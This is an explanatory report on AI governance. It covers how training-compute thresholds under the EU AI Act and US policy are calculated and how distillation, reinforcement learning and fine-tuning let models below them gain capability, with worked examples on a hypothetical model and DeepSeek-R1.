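# Model Size and Dangerous Capability: How Inference Compute and Post-Training Weaken Size Thresholds, and What to Use as Triggers

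## What size thresholds measure and why they were chosen

A size threshold places extra duties on the developer of an AI model once the model exceeds a stated size. Size here nearly always means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Two thresholds set the pattern. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and still in force, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. President Trump revoked the American order on taking office, but 10^26 remains the American reference point. California's legislature had already used it in a bill, which the governor vetoed. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither threshold covers the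 computation used to run a finished model.

### What the number counts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training covers every later adjustment of the parameters, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the parameters based on its scores. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, without changing its parameters.

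Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching the European threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because real training runs reach only part of the rated speed.

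Two numbers are enough for a decent estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward one, another 4N. With D training tokens in all:

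training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running cost per token ≈ 2 × N

Both rules apply to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N in the second rule counts only these active parameters. The rules also leave out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which is minor for short texts and grows with longer ones. The European Commission (2025) gives the 6ND rule in its guidelines for providers. In one of its worked examples, training a model of 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

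Now take a hypothetical dense model, S, with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

| Model S | |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Running cost per token | 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP |
| Growth needed to reach the European line | 3.5 times |
| Growth needed to reach the American line | 35 times |

S is below both thresholds, so neither would flag it. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes about one part in 4.5 billion of the compute used for training, so a user could put thousands of times more compute into a single answer and the amount would still be negligible compared with training.

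### Why compute was a reasonable stand-in for ability

The case for size thresholds rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law as parameters, data and compute grow, so multiplying one of these inputs by a fixed factor shrinks the loss by a fixed proportion. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and a tenfold increase in efficiently used compute cuts it by only about 11%. But the trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, so developers could plan around it.

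They were less right about how to spend the compute, advising that most of any increase go into more parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Measuring size by compute would have wrongly put the two models level, but that is a much smaller error than measuring by parameters, which would have put Gopher at four times Chinchilla's size.

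Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and S on about 470. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used to train S would have trained a model with about 155 billion parameters. A developer might still prefer S because a smaller model is far cheaper to run.

Loss, however, is only an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each only imperfectly. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, though they defend it as a first filter. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more sceptical. Capability can also rise abruptly as loss falls. The Institute for Law & AI article cites the early GPT-3 models, which could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Even the relationship between compute and loss is an observed pattern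 that is not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental settings and that a scaling law is a local fit.

Still, training compute was a sensible proxy at the time. Writers from Epoch AI, a research group, and from Google DeepMind's policy team estimated in 2025 that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. A compute threshold therefore mostly measured pre-training compute, which is what scaling laws describe. They think the proxy has been "steadily breaking down" since, as developers rely more on other methods.

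Data on released models partly support the original bet. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) related 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. So compute is a good guide to which models are at the frontier, but a much worse guide to the ranking of smaller models behind them, such as S. The study used only one benchmark. It also estimated compute with the 6ND rule, so it counts any gains from reinforcement learning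 or from copying a stronger model as the developer's or the model's own efficiency.

### The practical attractions

A good test of a model's abilities would track danger more closely than compute does. Regulators chose compute because it is more convenient, mainly because it can be estimated before training. A model can't be tested before it exists, but a developer has to reserve chips and set a budget before a large run starts. The AI Act's preamble states that providers can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft.

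Compute is also easy to count and check. The 6ND rule gives one estimate, and multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved gives another. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider can compare a developer's figure with the cloud company's records without seeing the training data or the model's design. The unit is the same for every company, while benchmark scores are harder to compare because developers can choose which tests to report and how hard to try on them.

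A high threshold also exempts students and small firms, because training runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips in 2024 cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper, and they cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

They also argue that the measure is hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute ends up with a weaker model. This is true only while methods stay fixed, and much of the change in AI since 2024 has been in methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and finds problems with all three things it says a threshold needs: that people can measure compute reliably, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it stays useful as the field changes.

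### Two errors, and what a filter is for

Training compute is an easily measured proxy for danger, so any threshold based on it makes two kinds of error. It misses dangerous models that fall below it, and it raises false alarms about harmless models above it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better measure. To catch S, the European threshold would have to drop below 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also catch every other model between the new threshold and the old one. The number of extra models depends on how low the threshold goes. By the Institute for Law & AI article's count, two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 had done so by the time of writing, whereas Heim and Koessler could find only a handful above 10^25 in July 2024.

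Some dangerous models fall below any workable compute threshold. The same article gives the example of MegaSyn, a specialised tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A compute threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover a large part of academic science.

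How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what happens to models above it. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. Costly safeguards should depend on a separate finding that a model is dangerous, based on evidence about the model itself. European law separates these two steps, at least on paper. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the category, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

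When a size threshold is used as a filter to decide which models to test, false alarms are much easier to correct than misses. The tests clear a model that was flagged wrongly, and the only loss is the cost of testing. If the filter misses a dangerous model, no tests follow, and nobody learns of the mistake until information arrives from another source. This is a reason to set a filter lower than a prohibition, provided that what it triggers stays inexpensive. It also makes the Commission's power to designate smaller models more important than its place as the second of two routes suggests, though that power is useful only if someone monitors models below the threshold.

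### Expressing other gains in units of compute

Fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning can all make a model more capable while barely increasing its training compute. Comparing these gains with a threshold requires a common unit, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To calculate it, researchers test a model trained with compute C, apply the improvement, and test the model again. They then estimate C′, the training compute an unimproved model of the same family would need to match the new score. The gain is C′/C.

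Suppose S scores 40% on some test, and 50% once its developer has taught it to use a search engine, while plain models of its family reach 50% only at 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by S's 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP gives a gain of 5. On that test, S now performs like a model above the European threshold. Any gain over 3.5 would have been enough, and most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave gains above 5 on the relevant benchmark.

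That does not make S equal to a 1.44 × 10^25 model in general, because more pre-training helps with nearly everything, while a search engine helps with looking things up. But a narrow gain can still matter to a regulator, since a misuser may need only one dangerous skill. Davidson and colleagues drew their numbers from other people's experiments, could often give only a lower bound, and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. Their method also assumes that the starting model used its compute optimally, which S, at 470 tokens per parameter, did not.

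Effective compute adjusts a model's whole training compute for the quality of the methods behind it, so that two models with the same value should be about equally capable. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) define it using "effective" parameters and data, which increase as methods improve even if the actual amounts stay the same. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The simplest way to calculate effective compute is to multiply training compute by a factor for improvements in method. Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements between the first and last parts of the period they studied were equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. If S dates from the end of that period, its effective compute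 is 7.5 × 2.9 × 10^24, or about 2.2 × 10^25 in the terms of early 2023, more than twice the European threshold. The same study gives a factor of 11 on a mathematics benchmark, which would put S's effective compute at about 3.2 × 10^25.

Effective-compute estimates depend on model size as well as the choice of test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes, by extrapolation, 88% of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes: the move from an older design to transformers, and the rebalancing of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects applying one multiplier to models of every size. On that evidence, a multiplier measured on the largest models would overstate S's effective compute. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that among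 major developers the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell about fifty-fold, so small models as released have improved a great deal. The findings may differ because the 2025 paper's result covers only pre-training, while Mertens and colleagues' result includes everything developers did to their models. Either way, an effective-compute figure for a model of S's size could be several times too high or too low.

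## Adding up a model's training compute

The 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP calculated for model S covers only pre-training. Suppose its developer then had a larger model, the teacher, write 100 billion tokens of worked examples, fine-tuned S on them, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Whether S crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how much of the compute behind these steps is counted, and existing counting rules differ on this.

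The rules with legal weight are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Act's preamble says that the count covers activities before deployment that are intended to make a model more capable, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Based on this, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

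Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose a narrower count. They would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about developers gaming a narrow count. They would include all compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system, whether or not it was needed, except for open resources that the developer got for free and work done only to reduce risks to society.

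### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Everyone agrees that pre-training and fine-tuning count, because both change the final parameters. The 6ND rule also covers fine-tuning. Fine-tuning S on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens, or 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under 1% of its pre-training compute. That share is realistic, given that Erben and colleagues make an educated guess of about 1% for the fine-tuning of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

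Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count because the model generates its own training text. In the version that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to chess puzzles, the model makes several attempts at each puzzle, and the algorithm scores each attempt against their average. Sampling those attempts uses compute before any parameter changes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the usual estimates of 2ND for sampling and 6ND for the update. If every sampled token also goes into an update, each token takes 8N FLOP, and S's reinforcement learning budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP covers about 2.25 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule alone would miss a quarter of that compute. It would miss far more if the developer discarded most attempts. If only one attempt in ten is worth training on, sampling takes 20ND for every 6ND of updating.

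Erben and colleagues count the sampling, since the attempts depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move, and training on that move used about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The Commission's rule also counts the sampling, but for a different reason. It includes the computation that generates any training data the public can't access.

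The assumption of a fifth is based on R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. There is no reason to expect that share to hold. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. For reinforcement learning to push S past 10^25, it would have to use about 2.5 times as much compute as pre-training.

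To spare developers paperwork, Erben and colleagues propose letting them skip detailed tracking of operations that together total less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This looks unwise. Post-training makes up 18% of S's training compute, so its developer could leave all the reinforcement learning out of the detailed accounts, although that is probably the stage a regulator would most like to see.

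### Text written by another model

At 2N FLOP per token, a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens. The European Commission counts this compute if the text is not publicly accessible. It also counts compute used for rejected text, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other internet data.

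Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble suggests counting it. They argue that the data keeps its value after the training run and can train other models, so generating it is more like compiling a dataset than training a model. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data elsewhere. Both arguments are reasonable, but this exclusion would make it easy for developers to avoid counting compute by shifting it to data generation.

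For S the disagreement hardly matters, because the disputed amount is about 1% of the total. Generating the data would be enough to take S over the European line only if the teacher generated more than 160 samples for each one kept. Other models rely much more on synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, with the stronger GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The same share for S would be 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.8 trillion tokens from the teacher, and would bring the total to about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European line.

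A teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token instead of finished text. Erben and colleagues do count the compute for this, since they class it as part of the training loop. But the amount counted then depends on when the teacher computes the probabilities, even though the student receives the same information either way. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes two conventions that researchers use when they compare training methods. They include the teacher's compute if it computes the probabilities during training, and leave it out of the online total if the probabilities were computed and stored beforehand.

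### Reward models, abandoned runs and repeated work

Some reinforcement learning relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't list an exemption for running one, so the general rule about contributing to capabilities presumably applies. Erben and colleagues say that when the reward model stays fixed during training, only the compute used to run it should count. They would count the compute used to train both models if the two train each other. Casper and colleagues' principle covers all the compute used to train and run the reward model.

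Suppose a simple program checked S's answers, so S needed no reward model. If the developer had instead used a reward model as large as S to read all 2.25 trillion tokens, running it would have added 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the total. Epoch AI objects to the exemption for training reward models because what reinforcement learning achieves depends largely on the quality of the scoring, and building a good reward model can take millions of sample answers.

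Rule-writers disagree more sharply about abandoned runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, leaves them out in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, comparing the lessons of failed experiments to those of anyone's earlier research. The Commission exempts experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches because a developer could otherwise hide a large part of a project, though they concede that research that later feeds into a model is a grey area. Under their rule, three abandoned full-length pre-training runs would take S past 10^25.

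A smaller dispute is whether to count repeated calculations. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. If it recomputes all of them, the chips perform about 8ND operations instead of the 6ND given by the standard rule. For S's pre-training, that is 3.8 × 10^24 operations instead of 2.9 × 10^24. The Commission and the Forum exclude the repeated calculations because they add nothing to capability. Casper and colleagues include them because the hardware does perform them.

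Sources disagree on whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt, for example, training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it, and would ask for an auditable justification. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions based on purpose, arguing that safety training often improves capabilities too. The Commission exempts evaluations and attempts to break a model's safeguards because it considers them diagnostic, but it has no general exemption for safety training.

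### The teacher's own training

Every item so far leaves S below the European line unless the amounts are extreme, but counting the teacher's training puts S over it. If the developer trained the teacher's 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times all the other items combined.

| Item | FLOP for S | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
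|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.9 × 10^24 | Count | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 × 10^22 | Count | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.8 × 10^23 | Count | Count | Count |
| Teacher's writing | 4.0 × 10^22 | Count | Leave out | Count |
| Teacher's training | 2.4 × 10^25 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Total | | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

The last column assumes that the teacher is not openly available and that the developer abandoned no large runs.

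Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Casper and colleagues call leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total the "distillation loophole". They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. The Commission's draft guidelines at the time counted the teacher's training compute, but the final annex does not.

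The case for leaving out teachers' compute is partly practical. One teacher can train many students, and a developer who pays to query another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset built from the answers of 17 models, many of them closed. They see no reliable way to decide how much of each model's training compute should count toward a student's total.

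Counting the teacher's compute in full doesn't give a sensible measure of ability either. It gives S a higher total than its own teacher, and would do the same for a model that had learned from only a few thousand of the teacher's answers. Under Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources, S's total would fall back to 3.5 × 10^24 if the teacher were another company's open-weight model, even though S had learned exactly the same things. (They suggest that regulators might still count a resource that the developer itself released within the previous six months or so.) The lower figure is misleading too, since a model trained with that much compute but no teacher would probably be weaker than S. For a filter that only decides which models to test, the higher figure is safer, though it would bring in a great many small models.

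Reused parameters raise a similar problem. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters built a model by further training the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. Casper and colleagues would exempt Qwen's original training because the model is free to download. The Commission's annex counts the training behind any parameters that a developer builds into a model, although separate considerations apply when one company modifies another's model. The counting rule also matters when a developer combines several models. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, joined into one mixture-of-experts model, come to 10^26 FLOP if one adds them up. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, at 10^25 FLOP, and they admit that this could let a developer hide compute.

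Casper and colleagues also propose that developers file an itemised account, listing each activity with its calculation, its estimates and any claimed exemption. This would be useful because no choice of boundary will suit every purpose. With the list, a regulator could recalculate S's total under a different rule in minutes, whereas it could learn nothing about the teacher from a single reported figure of 3.5 × 10^24.

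### Equal operations, unequal gains

Even a complete total counts every operation equally. Epoch AI argues that this is wrong by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related, and because o1 also uses more compute for each answer.

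In S's total, then, the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning may matter more than its 16% share suggests. One could weight each kind of compute separately, but nobody has good weights. According to Epoch AI, researchers have a poor understanding of how much each kind contributes and an even poorer one of how the kinds interact, since reasoning training works well only on a strong pre-trained model. In its estimates, Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them and leaves out synthetic data.

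### Estimating compute from outside

Some developers publish their totals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, close to S, and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. For other models, outsiders have to work out the total from what the developer has disclosed.

If the developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the 6ND rule is enough to estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B against a calculation that allowed for long texts, and the two differed by only about 6%. The main mistake to avoid is counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so an outsider who used the larger number would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 23.

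The alternative is to estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. The least certain input is usually the share of their rated speed that the chips achieved. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of three. For example, knowing only that S's developer had used 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days would give an estimate anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Guessing the wrong number format can put the estimate off by another factor of two, because chips run about twice as fast when they store each number in half as many bits.

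Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. Chen and colleagues report that the final training run for their larger model took three weeks, and that they never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the cluster could not have done more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Their own training, not counting the compute used to train Qwen, was therefore well under the European threshold.

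For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found a gap of at most about twofold. They suggest requiring developers to report both figures, since a large gap would be a reason to look for something missing. The Commission lets developers choose either method and accepts an error of 30%. None of this would change the answer for S, because 30% more than 3.5 × 10^24 is still only 4.6 × 10^24. Counting the teacher multiplies the total by eight, so for a model like S, the choice of what to count matters much more than how it is measured.

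These error ranges come from unusually open developers. When a developer discloses almost nothing, an outsider can still estimate compute from benchmark scores, using the trend that links the two. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks, to find models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. The method is weak for estimating actual totals, because models differ widely in efficiency, as Mertens and colleagues found, and a model taught by a stronger one, like S, will look as if it used more compute than it did. An unexpectedly high score is a good reason to ask a developer questions, but it can't show that the developer lied.

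Cloud companies have better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much compute each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper limit on the compute used by any training run there, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing. Few customers rent enough chips to matter. The limit fails when a developer splits the work between several companies or owns its chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that $31 million of hardware could reach 10^25 FLOP while spread across clusters too small to be covered by any registration rule proposed so far.

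## Estimating what reinforcement learning and fine-tuning add

Reinforcement learning makes up 16% of S's training compute, but that share doesn't show how much it improved the model. The best-documented case is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a detailed account of its training.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the recipe for R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained straight from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any worked examples. Each training step went as follows:

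1. The model wrote 16 different answers to each of 32 problems.
2. A program scored every answer, mainly on whether the final result was correct.
3. The algorithm compared each score with the others for the same problem: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, within limits that kept each change small.

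Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With this simple recipe, the model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

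Answers in which the model checks its steps or tries a second approach are right more often, so training reinforces those habits without anyone telling the model how to reason. R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens during training, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, reports the same figures. The gain slightly overstates the method's effect, because the starting score is that of a raw base model, which has had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base and ordinary post-training,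 scored 39.2%.

The training was cheap. It took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, since so much of the work is generating text. That gives:

101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 5–20% ≈ 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 0.5–2% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for pre-training. The number of answers R1-Zero generated supports this estimate. It generated about 5.3 million, and even if every one had run to the maximum length, the rule of 8N FLOP per token gives only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of one-fifth, which S's reinforcement learning budget is based on, therefore looks at least nine times too high for R1-Zero.

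DeepSeek trained R1 itself by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which made the answers more readable and the model more generally useful. The whole project, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates R1's total training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that R1 still matched the reported performance of o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

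R1 matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 compared with o1's 79.2%. It was a few points behind on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with 71.5% compared with 75.7%. It was far behind on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, with 30.1% compared with 47.0%. So a model well below the threshold had caught up in reasoning but not in knowledge, which some kinds of misuse depend on.

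OpenAI's models show a similar jump from GPT-4o to o1. Besides leading on GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI. Whether the two share a base model is still a guess, although SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, treats it as established. R1 is better evidence because DeepSeek states which base model it used.

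Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because both reasoning models also write much longer answers. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in R1-Zero's training, the model's accuracy and answer length both jumped. Taking the most common of several answers raised its AIME score further, to 86.7%, without additional training. The gains are better treated as the combined effect of reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it makes worthwhile.

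### Converting a gain into compute

A simple formula turns R1's improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, provided one has a curve showing how plain models of the same family improve with training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds b points on some test, and the new training adds d points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/b)

V3 and R1 are convenient to compare because they have the same base model. No published curve covers all these tests for DeepSeek's models, so the last column below uses an illustrative assumption that ten times the compute adds 20 points on each test.

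| Test | V3 | R1 | Compute-equivalent gain if b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 107 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 2.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 1.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% | 0.7 |

V3's pre-training used about a third of the compute that would meet the European threshold. On these assumptions, R1 performs like a model above the threshold in mathematics and science, but like one below it in everything else. On IF-Eval, R1 performs like a model smaller than V3.

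The gains vary mainly because DeepSeek aimed its reinforcement learning at problems a program can check quickly. The company says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each answer took too long, and R1 improved little there. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, could also inflate a gain. DeepSeek filtered its data but acknowledges that paraphrased questions could have slipped through. Contamination probably doesn't explain the jump in mathematics, though, because the score still rose from 43.2% to 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended.

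The estimated gain depends as much on the slope as on the scores, because the slope is in the exponent. If ten times the compute added 40 points on GPQA Diamond instead of 20, the gain would be 2.0, and R1 would fall back below the line. If it added 10 points, the gain would be 17. A straight line also fits poorly near 0% and 100%, where scores flatten out. If no plain model has reached the new score, the curve has to be extended beyond the data, and the result should be reported as a lower bound.

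The V3 comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning added, since V3 had already been trained on outputs from an R1 model. A regulator who wants a usable number should fix the token budget for both models and publish the curve. The regulator should also choose a test close to the danger in question, because a gain of 107 on competition mathematics does not justify multiplying R1's compute by 107 when assessing biological risk.

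### The growing share of reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's 2% was soon out of date. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. By January 2026 the firm reported that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning and that major gains in capability were coming from it (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

A month later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* described a coding model whose post-training used more compute than its base model's pre-training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built the model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor. According to Cursor, performance on its internal coding benchmark kept improving as it added compute, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

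Cursor built its next models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor continued pre-training it on code, then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the software in which the model would work. The result, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. But when Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it also said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. Evidently Cursor still thought a larger model was worth training, even after getting this far through post-training.

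It's unclear how much more capability a given amount of reinforcement learning compute adds than the same amount of pre-training compute. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas R1-Zero's training gave one score to an answer that could be tens of thousands of tokens long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that this is a poor use of compute. In response to similar arguments, Epoch AI says that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1.

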